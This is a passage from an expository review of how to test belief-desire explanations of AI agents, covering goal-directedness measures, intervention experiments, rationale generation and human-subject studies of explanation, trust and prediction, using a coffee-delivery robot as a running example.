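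3. Change what the robot supposedly wants, believes or plans, and see whether its behaviour changes as the model implies.
4. Apply the method that produced the model to agents whose goals the investigator already knows.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* responds directly to its inputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and mostly chooses actions that lead to it. The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case. For a neural network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

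Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a number. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, then

P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions under the agent description, averaged over a list of possible goals and over how often the agent makes mistakes. M_device is the probability of the same actions under the device description, averaged over possible device rules.

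The averaging automatically penalises descriptions with many adjustable parts. Suppose the coffee robot takes ten steps, choosing among four directions each time, and each step is the single best one for reaching the coffee machine. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, an agent with this goal takes these ten steps with probability 1/11, or 1/44 once we allow for three other possible goals. A device needs a separate response for each kind of situation. If the robot meets five kinds of situation twice each, and responds the same way both times, the device description gives the steps a probability of 1/10 for each kind and 1/100,000 overall. The agent description is more than 2,000 times as likely. If the robot had only rolled straight down an empty corridor, the device description would give a probability of 1/286, and the agent description would be only 6.5 times as likely.

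Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a grid with walls and four balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to the square in front and its own last move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
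| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The fifth path counts as an agent's only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without this allowance, the agent score was 92.1, worse than the device description's. An investigator who considers only one desire at a time could therefore mistake a robot running two errands for a device.

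For the random path, the device description has a probability of 0.92, but both descriptions do worse than pure guessing, which gives each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 and scores 100 × ln 4 = 138.6. Pure guessing is therefore worth including as a third description. The result also depends on which goals and devices are listed. "It wants to avoid walls" was not among the possible goals, and a device with a memory might have matched some of the paths that favoured an agent.

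### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a proposed goal predicts a policy. They consider policies that pursue the goal with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. In the settings they compute, these follow the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with β setting the competence. The score is the improvement over guessing at the best value of β:

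MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. The investigator therefore has to check the sign of β before concluding that the mouse wants the cheese.

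The score doesn't change if someone rescales the goal's values, and it is zero for any outcome the agent can't influence. But it can't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect one outcome only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one, when all possible goals defined on each are considered. If the robot can affect its coffee supply only through where it goes, it will score at least as high for its location as for its coffee supply.

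The score also favours goals that are narrower than the real one. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region. For the best policy, the score for the true reward was 37.8 when the region was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because more policies do well on an easier task. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest squares. Similarly, a robot that would accept coffee from any machine but always uses the nearest may score higher for wanting coffee from that machine than for wanting coffee from any machine.

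A low score may only mean that the agent is clumsy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose the coffee robot completes 60 per cent of its deliveries and a random policy completes 10 per cent. Suppose also that, in separate tests, the robot finds the machine 90 per cent of the time and fills the cup 80 per cent of the time, so it could complete 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of its deliveries. Its goal-directedness is then (60 − 10) / (72 − 10) = 0.81. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models tasks such as building the tallest tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when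 that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. They often took too few measurements while building, so it would be false to explain those towers by saying that the models didn't know how to measure the blocks.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that any such score measures only the fit between a formal model and a system. One of its arguments is that goals come at different levels of detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This is a fair criticism of a score computed from a fixed record of behaviour, but an experimenter can swap the cheese for another kind or feed the mouse beforehand, and the three descriptions then predict different behaviour.

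### Prediction in new situations

The second test compares the belief-desire model with a plain lookup, which finds the most similar recorded situation and predicts the robot's usual action there. The investigator builds both from the same recordings and finalizes them before collecting any new behaviour.

In an invented case, the model correctly predicts 92 per cent of the robot's destinations on ordinary days and the lookup predicts 91 per cent. Even with enough data to be sure that the one-point gap is real, this is almost no evidence that the model is true of the policy. Ordinary situations recur, so anyone who knows what the robot did last time can usually predict what it will do next.

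The investigator then sets up 100 altered situations, with the coffee machine in the meeting room, say, or the shop shut at noon. The model now predicts 70 per cent of the destinations and the lookup 40 per cent. The margin of error on the first figure is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09

or 9 points, and the margin on the second is similar. A gap of 30 points is far too large to be chance, so the model contains information about the robot that its usual actions don't provide. This calculation assumes that the 100 situations are independent. If they are ten versions each of ten alterations, the evidence may be closer to that from ten situations.

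Whether 70 per cent is a good result depends on how predictable the robot is. If its policy sends it to the shop with probability 0.75 and to the kitchen with probability 0.25 in each altered situation, no model can be right more than 75 per cent of the time on average. The investigator can find this ceiling by running the policy many times in each situation and noting how often it makes its most common choice.

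The wrong predictions can also indicate which part of the model is at fault. If most of them come from situations where Ann is hard to see, the investigator should first check what the model assumes about the robot's perception.

### Removing the goal, falsifying the belief, blocking the plan

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by *outcome devaluation*. They train an animal or person to perform an action for some outcome, then make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for machines, in which the experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

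Neither works on a coffee robot whose training has ended, because it no longer learns from rewards and can't understand the announcement. The investigator has to devalue the coffee in a way the robot can register, such as putting a full cup in its gripper. Similar changes can test the other parts of the model:

| Change | What the model predicts | What else could be true if it's wrong |
|---|---|---|
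| Give the robot a full cup before it leaves | It doesn't go for coffee | The trip is a habit, or the robot wants something else in the kitchen |
| Put a life-size photograph of Ann in her empty chair | It goes to her office | The photograph doesn't fool the camera, or the trips don't depend on whether Ann seems to be in |
| Lock the usual door to the kitchen | It takes another route or goes elsewhere for coffee | It learned a route and not a goal, or it doesn't know another way |

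Each failure has at least two explanations, so the investigator needs further trials to choose between them. The robot might stop when it has a full cup only because it never carried one out of the office in training. Giving it an equally heavy box would help rule out that explanation.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) includes such controls in its main test. A language model chooses one of six actions, such as taking option A or deferring the decision. The experimenters decide in advance which action should follow from each version of the situation and don't show this to the model. They check whether the action changes in the right direction when the decisive fact changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. The wording of the model's reasons doesn't affect the score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for the wrong action.

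Arghal and colleagues show how changing the environment can expose a desire that an explanation has left out. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just following habits tied to a particular layout. But when they added a key with no door to unlock, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model collected it 67 per cent of the time. The explanation that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its behaviour but not its attraction to keys, which the researchers suspect comes from text about games in its training data.

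Arghal and colleagues also tested whether false beliefs could explain the model's mistakes. They decoded a map of the grid from its activations and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This figure overstates the support for false beliefs, because some mistakes will fit a faulty map by luck. Across all moves, the decoded map accounted for 82.5 per cent and the real grid for about 87 per cent, so assuming that the model represented the grid correctly would have explained more of its moves. They think the decoded map did worse partly because they reduced the model's vague representation of each location to a single square.

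### Agents with known goals

With an ordinary robot, nobody has a known correct answer to compare the belief-desire model with. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) propose creating one by training several agents in the same environment on different rewards. They use it to test whether people can identify an agent's goal from an explanation, but researchers can also use it to test the method that produces the explanations.

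For example, an investigator could train 20 robots, four for each of five goals, and hide the rewards from whoever applies the method. Guessing would find the right goal for about four robots. If the method finds it for 16, it clearly works on robots of this kind, though with such a small sample its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The investigator should also include some robots that move at random or follow simple reflexes. If the method attributes desires to those robots too, it would probably attribute them to any robot, whether or not the robot has them.

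The reward used to train an agent may not match the goal the agent learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run right. Before using a trained agent in the test, the investigator should therefore check that it pursues the intended goal in situations where other goals would lead it elsewhere.

Sub-goals are harder to check. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that there is no known objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. One can avoid this problem by using a policy whose priorities are known. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores explanations of such a policy, in which a rescue engineer should deal with rubble before exploring new rooms. In one explanation, the engineer will go south to get closer to the rubble, and in another, to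 get closer to an unexplored room. Both predict the right action, so a test that scored only the next action would pass both, even though the second gets the intention wrong.

An agent trained to reach any goal it is given may still fail to reach it. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to go to any named square on a grid, rewarding them only on arrival. In the main experiment, on an 8-by-8 grid, the agents reached the named square from 44 per cent of starting points on average, and from 26 per cent in the worst training run.

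Dash found that the agent's moves in the squares next to the goal are enough to predict most of the failures. *Local goal support* is the share of these squares from which the agent would step onto the goal. If it is zero, the agent can never reach the goal from elsewhere, because the last step has to start from a neighbouring square. Dash predicted failure whenever the support was one half or less, and counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of starting points. In the main experiment, 92 per cent of the predicted failures were real, and these made up 93 per cent of all failures. High support is less conclusive, because even when every neighbouring square led to the goal, between 0.7 and 11 per cent of goals failed, depending on the set-up. In these cases the agent got stuck elsewhere before it came near the goal.

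Across all the experiments, in 54 per cent of the combinations of training run and goal, journeys from at least half of the grid ended in the same wrong square or loop. "It is going there because it wants to reach the named square" would be a poor explanation of those journeys, even though reaching that square was the goal in both the training and the instructions. Dash's rule does not refer to beliefs or desires, so it would be a strong rival to a belief-desire model that claimed to predict the same failures.

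### Fluent reasons that aren't the cause

An explanation can sound right and have nothing to do with what caused the action. The clearest example is *rationale generation*, in which a program learns from human commentary to give reasons for a machine's actions. For *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They turned the commentary into rules for generating sentences, then trained a neural network to translate a situation, an action and its result into a suitable sentence.

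The network's sentences matched the right rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always using the most common rule. But the rules came from what people had said about their own play, so this accuracy measures agreement with human commentary. Ehsan and colleagues state that the sentences need not reflect how the agent makes its decisions. They wanted explanations that were quick and easy for non-experts to follow.

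Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (*Automated Rationale Generation*, 2019) collected over 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players and trained two versions of the generator. One received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, and the other received the whole board. In a study with 128 people, explanations from both versions got much better ratings than randomly chosen ones, including for how well they justified the action. But the actions came from human players, so the ratings can't show that the generator explains a trained agent correctly.

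In a second study, 48 people had more confidence in an agent with the whole-board explanations, and 15 had more confidence in one with the narrower explanations. But the researchers had found that a reinforcement learning agent could play well with only a limited view of the board. The whole-board explanations could cite a distant log that such an agent had no information about.

These explanations could do well in a test on ordinary situations, since the reasons people give often fit what a competent agent does. The other tests are more likely to expose them. Suppose two coffee robots turn left at the same spot, one to get coffee and the other to recharge. A generator that receives only the situation and the action has to give both the same explanation or choose between explanations at random, so it can't reliably identify the goal each robot was trained to pursue. In Frogger, the experimenter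 can move a log that the agent can't see, which may change the explanation but can't change the agent's next move. It also helps to ask for the reason before the action, as with a parallel model.

### What a pass establishes

On Dennett's predictive reading, if a belief-desire model predicts a policy's behavior in altered situations better than simpler models do, we are justified in attributing those beliefs and desires to the policy, at least in situations like those tested. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that talk of agency may be only a useful heuristic for what is really a mechanism. It replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is good evidence that it is one.

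But success doesn't show that this is the only good model. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, points out that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. So the investigator can say only that the model did better than the rivals in the test.

A realist would want more evidence, even if the robot passed all the interventions on its surroundings. If it goes to Ann's office because of the photograph, Ann's appearance affects where it goes. This doesn't show that an internal state represents her presence, because a direct link from the image to the action would have the same effect. Finding the right goal for 16 of 20 trained robots is a reason to trust the method on similar robots, but the rewards used in training don't show what form the goal takes inside the network.

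To show that a suspected belief or desire causes behaviour, the investigator has to edit it inside the network and get the predicted change in behaviour, as researchers did with the planned routes in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this with their language model. Editing a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map didn't change the model's moves. Edits had an effect only when they covered every layer, either in the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The decoded map is therefore evidence of what information the model has, but a realist couldn't yet say that the model turned left because it believed the goal was on the left.

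## Testing whether the explanations help people

A belief-desire model can accurately describe the coffee robot and still not help the people who work with it. A colleague may find its explanations too long, or understand them but still be unable to predict where the robot will go tomorrow. Studies with human participants measure at least four outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

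| Outcome | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these explanations do you like best? |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand why the robot did this? |
| Trust | How much do you trust the robot? |
| Prediction | Where will the robot go next? |

### Which explanations people prefer

The coffee example has its own survey. Winikoff and colleagues told 109 people about Jo's search for coffee, with a different choice of coffee for each of three groups, and asked them to rank five explanations. If Jo went to Ann's office, the explanations were roughly:

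- this was the best coffee available, and Jo had no money (a valuing and a belief);
- this was the best coffee available (a general valuing);
- this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's (a specific valuing);
- Jo had no money, and Ann was in (beliefs);
- Jo wanted coffee, and Ann was in (a desire and a belief).

People ranked the first and third explanations above the others. The general valuing alone came last, except in the group where Jo went to the shop, which had the best coffee. Two of the three groups also preferred the valuing with beliefs to the specific valuing alone.

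In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) tested five explanations of why an imaginary phone assistant, SAM, bought its owner a bus ticket home without asking, although the owner usually walks or cycles. Including a valuing (the bus is quickest, which SAM believes matters most to the owner) multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by 11. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7. If these effects simply multiply, people would choose valuings with beliefs over beliefs with desires about six times in seven (odds of 11 to 1.7, since both include beliefs). Forward links, such as buying the ticket in order to catch the bus, cut the odds by more than two-thirds, but only one of the five explanations had a link, and it was also the longest.

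Explanations that gave only the robot's desires did badly in a study by Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They asked 33 people at universities to imagine a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to put the cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5.

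| Content of the explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The unexpected action | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The relevant circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| The relevant circumstances | 4.38 |

In the dishwasher scenario, the relevant circumstance is that the robot can't open the door with its hands full.

Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. According to the fitted equation, 42 per cent of people who were not surprised at all would want one, compared with 89 per cent of those in the middle of the scale. The analysis seems to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent, so these figures are less certain than they look. Wang and colleagues propose that a robot should keep a list of the actions people expect to follow one another and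 explain itself only when it departs from it.

A much larger study seems to contradict the low rating for goals. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people watched animated driving scenes and explained a car's behaviour in their own words, and another 382 rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better they rated it, and no other feature predicted the ratings as well. It made no difference whether the people writing the explanations thought the car drove itself. Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38 per cent of the answers mentioned a purpose.

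The two results are probably compatible. The kitchen robot's user had given it the goal, so hearing the goal again didn't help, whereas the people rating the driving explanations didn't know where the car was going. Most of the driving explanations also combined a purpose with other kinds of cause. The same people judged both purpose and quality, though, so an explanation they liked may have seemed more purposeful.

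People in these surveys liked explanations that cite valuings, which is a problem for anyone deriving a model from behaviour because valuings are easy to get wrong. The false preference for kitchen coffee on Fridays, when the shop was actually shut, is an explanation of this kind.

### Contrastive explanations, full explanations and none

Winikoff's 2026 study measured several outcomes in the same people. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none.

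People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people given full explanations did. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system. People given no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which didn't differ significantly from those of either other group, so there is no clear evidence that either kind of explanation increased trust compared with giving none.

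At the end, all participants compared full and contrastive explanations. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air. But someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation mentioned. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

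The other scenario where people preferred the full explanation involved a drone with a low battery. In both scenarios, however, people who had received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had received no explanation.

Contrastive explanations improved felt understanding in only one of the six scenarios, with a p-value of 0.041. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 22 per cent of the time even if there were no real effect.

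Winikoff suspects that full explanations did badly because they were too long or complex. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone's task was to deliver supplies, but the full explanation cited a task to guide a first responder. The contrastive explanations did not contain this apparent mistake. Participants rated their overall trust in the drone after reading these scenarios, so the mistake may also account for part of the difference.

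### Trust and warranted trust

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines a person's trust in a system as their belief that it will keep to some "contract", such as delivering coffee without spilling it, when they have something to lose if it doesn't. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so warranted trust in a coffee-delivering robot should fall if the robot starts spilling coffee. The paper adds that people can trust a system without being able to anticipate what it will do.

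To see why the distinction matters, suppose people can either send the robot for coffee or fetch it themselves (the numbers are invented).

| | Send a reliable robot | Send an unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 30% |

In a study with only the reliable robot, the two explanations would seem equally good. But explanation A also persuades people to rely on a robot that will fail. Winikoff's robot and drone behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate, but the results can't show whether contrastive explanations work like A or like B.

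The survey questions are also a problem. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people whether they trusted SAM *because* it could give a relevant explanation, which combines a question about trust with one about its cause. Gyevnar and colleagues asked whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car. This comes closer to measuring warranted trust, but people may be wrong about how well they can judge. Participants also had nothing to lose if the imaginary systems failed, so their answers may not have measured trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it.

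People's trust in a system also partly reflects their general trust in technology, which had a correlation of 0.46 with trust in SAM, 0.52 with trust in the pancake robot and 0.38 with trust in the drone. Researchers should therefore assign people to explanations at random, as Winikoff did in 2026.

Research on robots that reason about people's beliefs has a similar gap. According to *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people tend to find such robots more helpful and trustworthy, but none of the studies it reviews used criteria designed for evaluating explanations.

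### Predicting what an agent will do

Predictions are harder to misjudge, because researchers can compare them with what the agent does. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 29 people watched part of a simulated rescue, predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. A language model wrote some of the explanations, using a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour. These explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 80 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and a human expert's.

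The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with those the language model wrote from raw recordings, but participants showed no significant preference for the tree-based ones. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably detect false statements. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a learned policy.

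In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a hundred people saw four kinds of explanation for neural networks trained to play *Ms. Pac-Man* and tried to identify each network's goal. The possible goals were eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly, so guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
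|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Highlighted parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from its next action as from the video, but identified far fewer goals. When shown the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and only 28 per cent of those were right. The expected rewards, which come closest to stating the agent's beliefs, helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign.

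Other researchers have asked people to infer a learned agent's preferences, which is close to inferring its valuings. One technique, *reward decomposition*, divides the agent's estimate of future reward by source, such as ordinary pills and power pills. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), it improved people's judgements of what agents preferred in both a driving simulation and Pac-Man. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people studied an agent playing a strategy game. Only those given both the divided rewards and a display of what the agent was attending to understood the agent significantly better than the control group did.

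*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combines reward decomposition with a comparison between what the agent did and what it could have done. Winikoff notes that, as in his own study, people did not always prefer the most effective explanations.

Even knowing what an agent wants may not help people make decisions. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people saw altered images that would have made an agent act differently. The images helped them recognise the agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a task. People were also less satisfied with one version of the images than with no explanation.

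None of these experiments tested whether a derived account of a learned agent's beliefs, desires and valuings helps people predict what it will do.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

In the surveys about coffee, SAM and pancakes, the researchers had invented the agent, so they knew the correct explanation without having to infer what the agent wanted. The results therefore indicate what people like to hear when the explanation is right, but a model derived from a learned policy will sometimes be wrong.

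In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of explanations. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlights marking the part of each graph that supposedly decided its class. The highlights overlapped the part that actually decided it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

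People's predictions were worse when the highlights were 70 per cent correct than when they were 100 per cent correct, but no worse at 55 per cent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some people predicted well above chance, and some of those whose predictions were accurate described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's own ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlights were entirely correct. If this also applies to belief-desire explanations, ratings will be least informative when the explanations contain errors.

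The apparent tolerance for small errors may not carry over to belief-desire explanations. A highlight slightly out of place still covers most of the right region, but one wrong belief or desire can reverse a prediction. If the robot went to the kitchen on Friday because it believed the shop was shut, it should go to the shop on Monday. Someone who was wrongly told that it prefers kitchen coffee will expect it in the kitchen again.

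### A study that would fill the gap

Researchers could train several coffee robots with different goals, derive a belief-desire model of each, and check the models against the robots' behaviour in altered situations. Participants would then watch the same recordings of a robot, with one of four accompaniments:

1. no explanation;
2. a plain summary of its habits, such as "when Ann is out, it usually goes to the shop";
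3. belief-desire explanations from the derived model;
4. the same explanations with one factor replaced by a plausible false one, such as a preference for kitchen coffee instead of the belief that the shop was shut.

If people predict better with the belief-desire explanations than with the summary of habits, beliefs and desires are useful for more than summarising past behaviour. Comparing the true explanations with the altered ones would show how much errors in an explanation matter. All the explanations should be about the same length, because Gyevnar and colleagues found that people rate longer ones more highly.

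The main measure would be the percentage of the robot's destinations that people predict correctly in 20 new situations, without feedback. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent's next action can be easy to guess and may explain little about a long task, so destinations are a better choice to predict. In many of the situations, the true and false explanations should imply different destinations, as they would on a Monday when the shop is open.

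If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is only a guess, then an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 10)² = 63 people per group.

Correcting for three planned comparisons raises this to about 84, or 336 people in all.

To measure warranted trust, the researchers could include some unreliable robots and pay participants according to their decisions. Participants who send a robot might earn 10 pence if the coffee arrives and nothing if it doesn't, while those who fetch the coffee themselves always earn 5 pence. A good explanation should make people more willing to send the reliable robots and less willing to send the unreliable ones.

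Participants should also rate how much they liked the explanations and how well they understood the robot. If the false explanations get ratings as high as the true ones but lead to worse predictions, developers shouldn't use ratings to decide which explanations to give.
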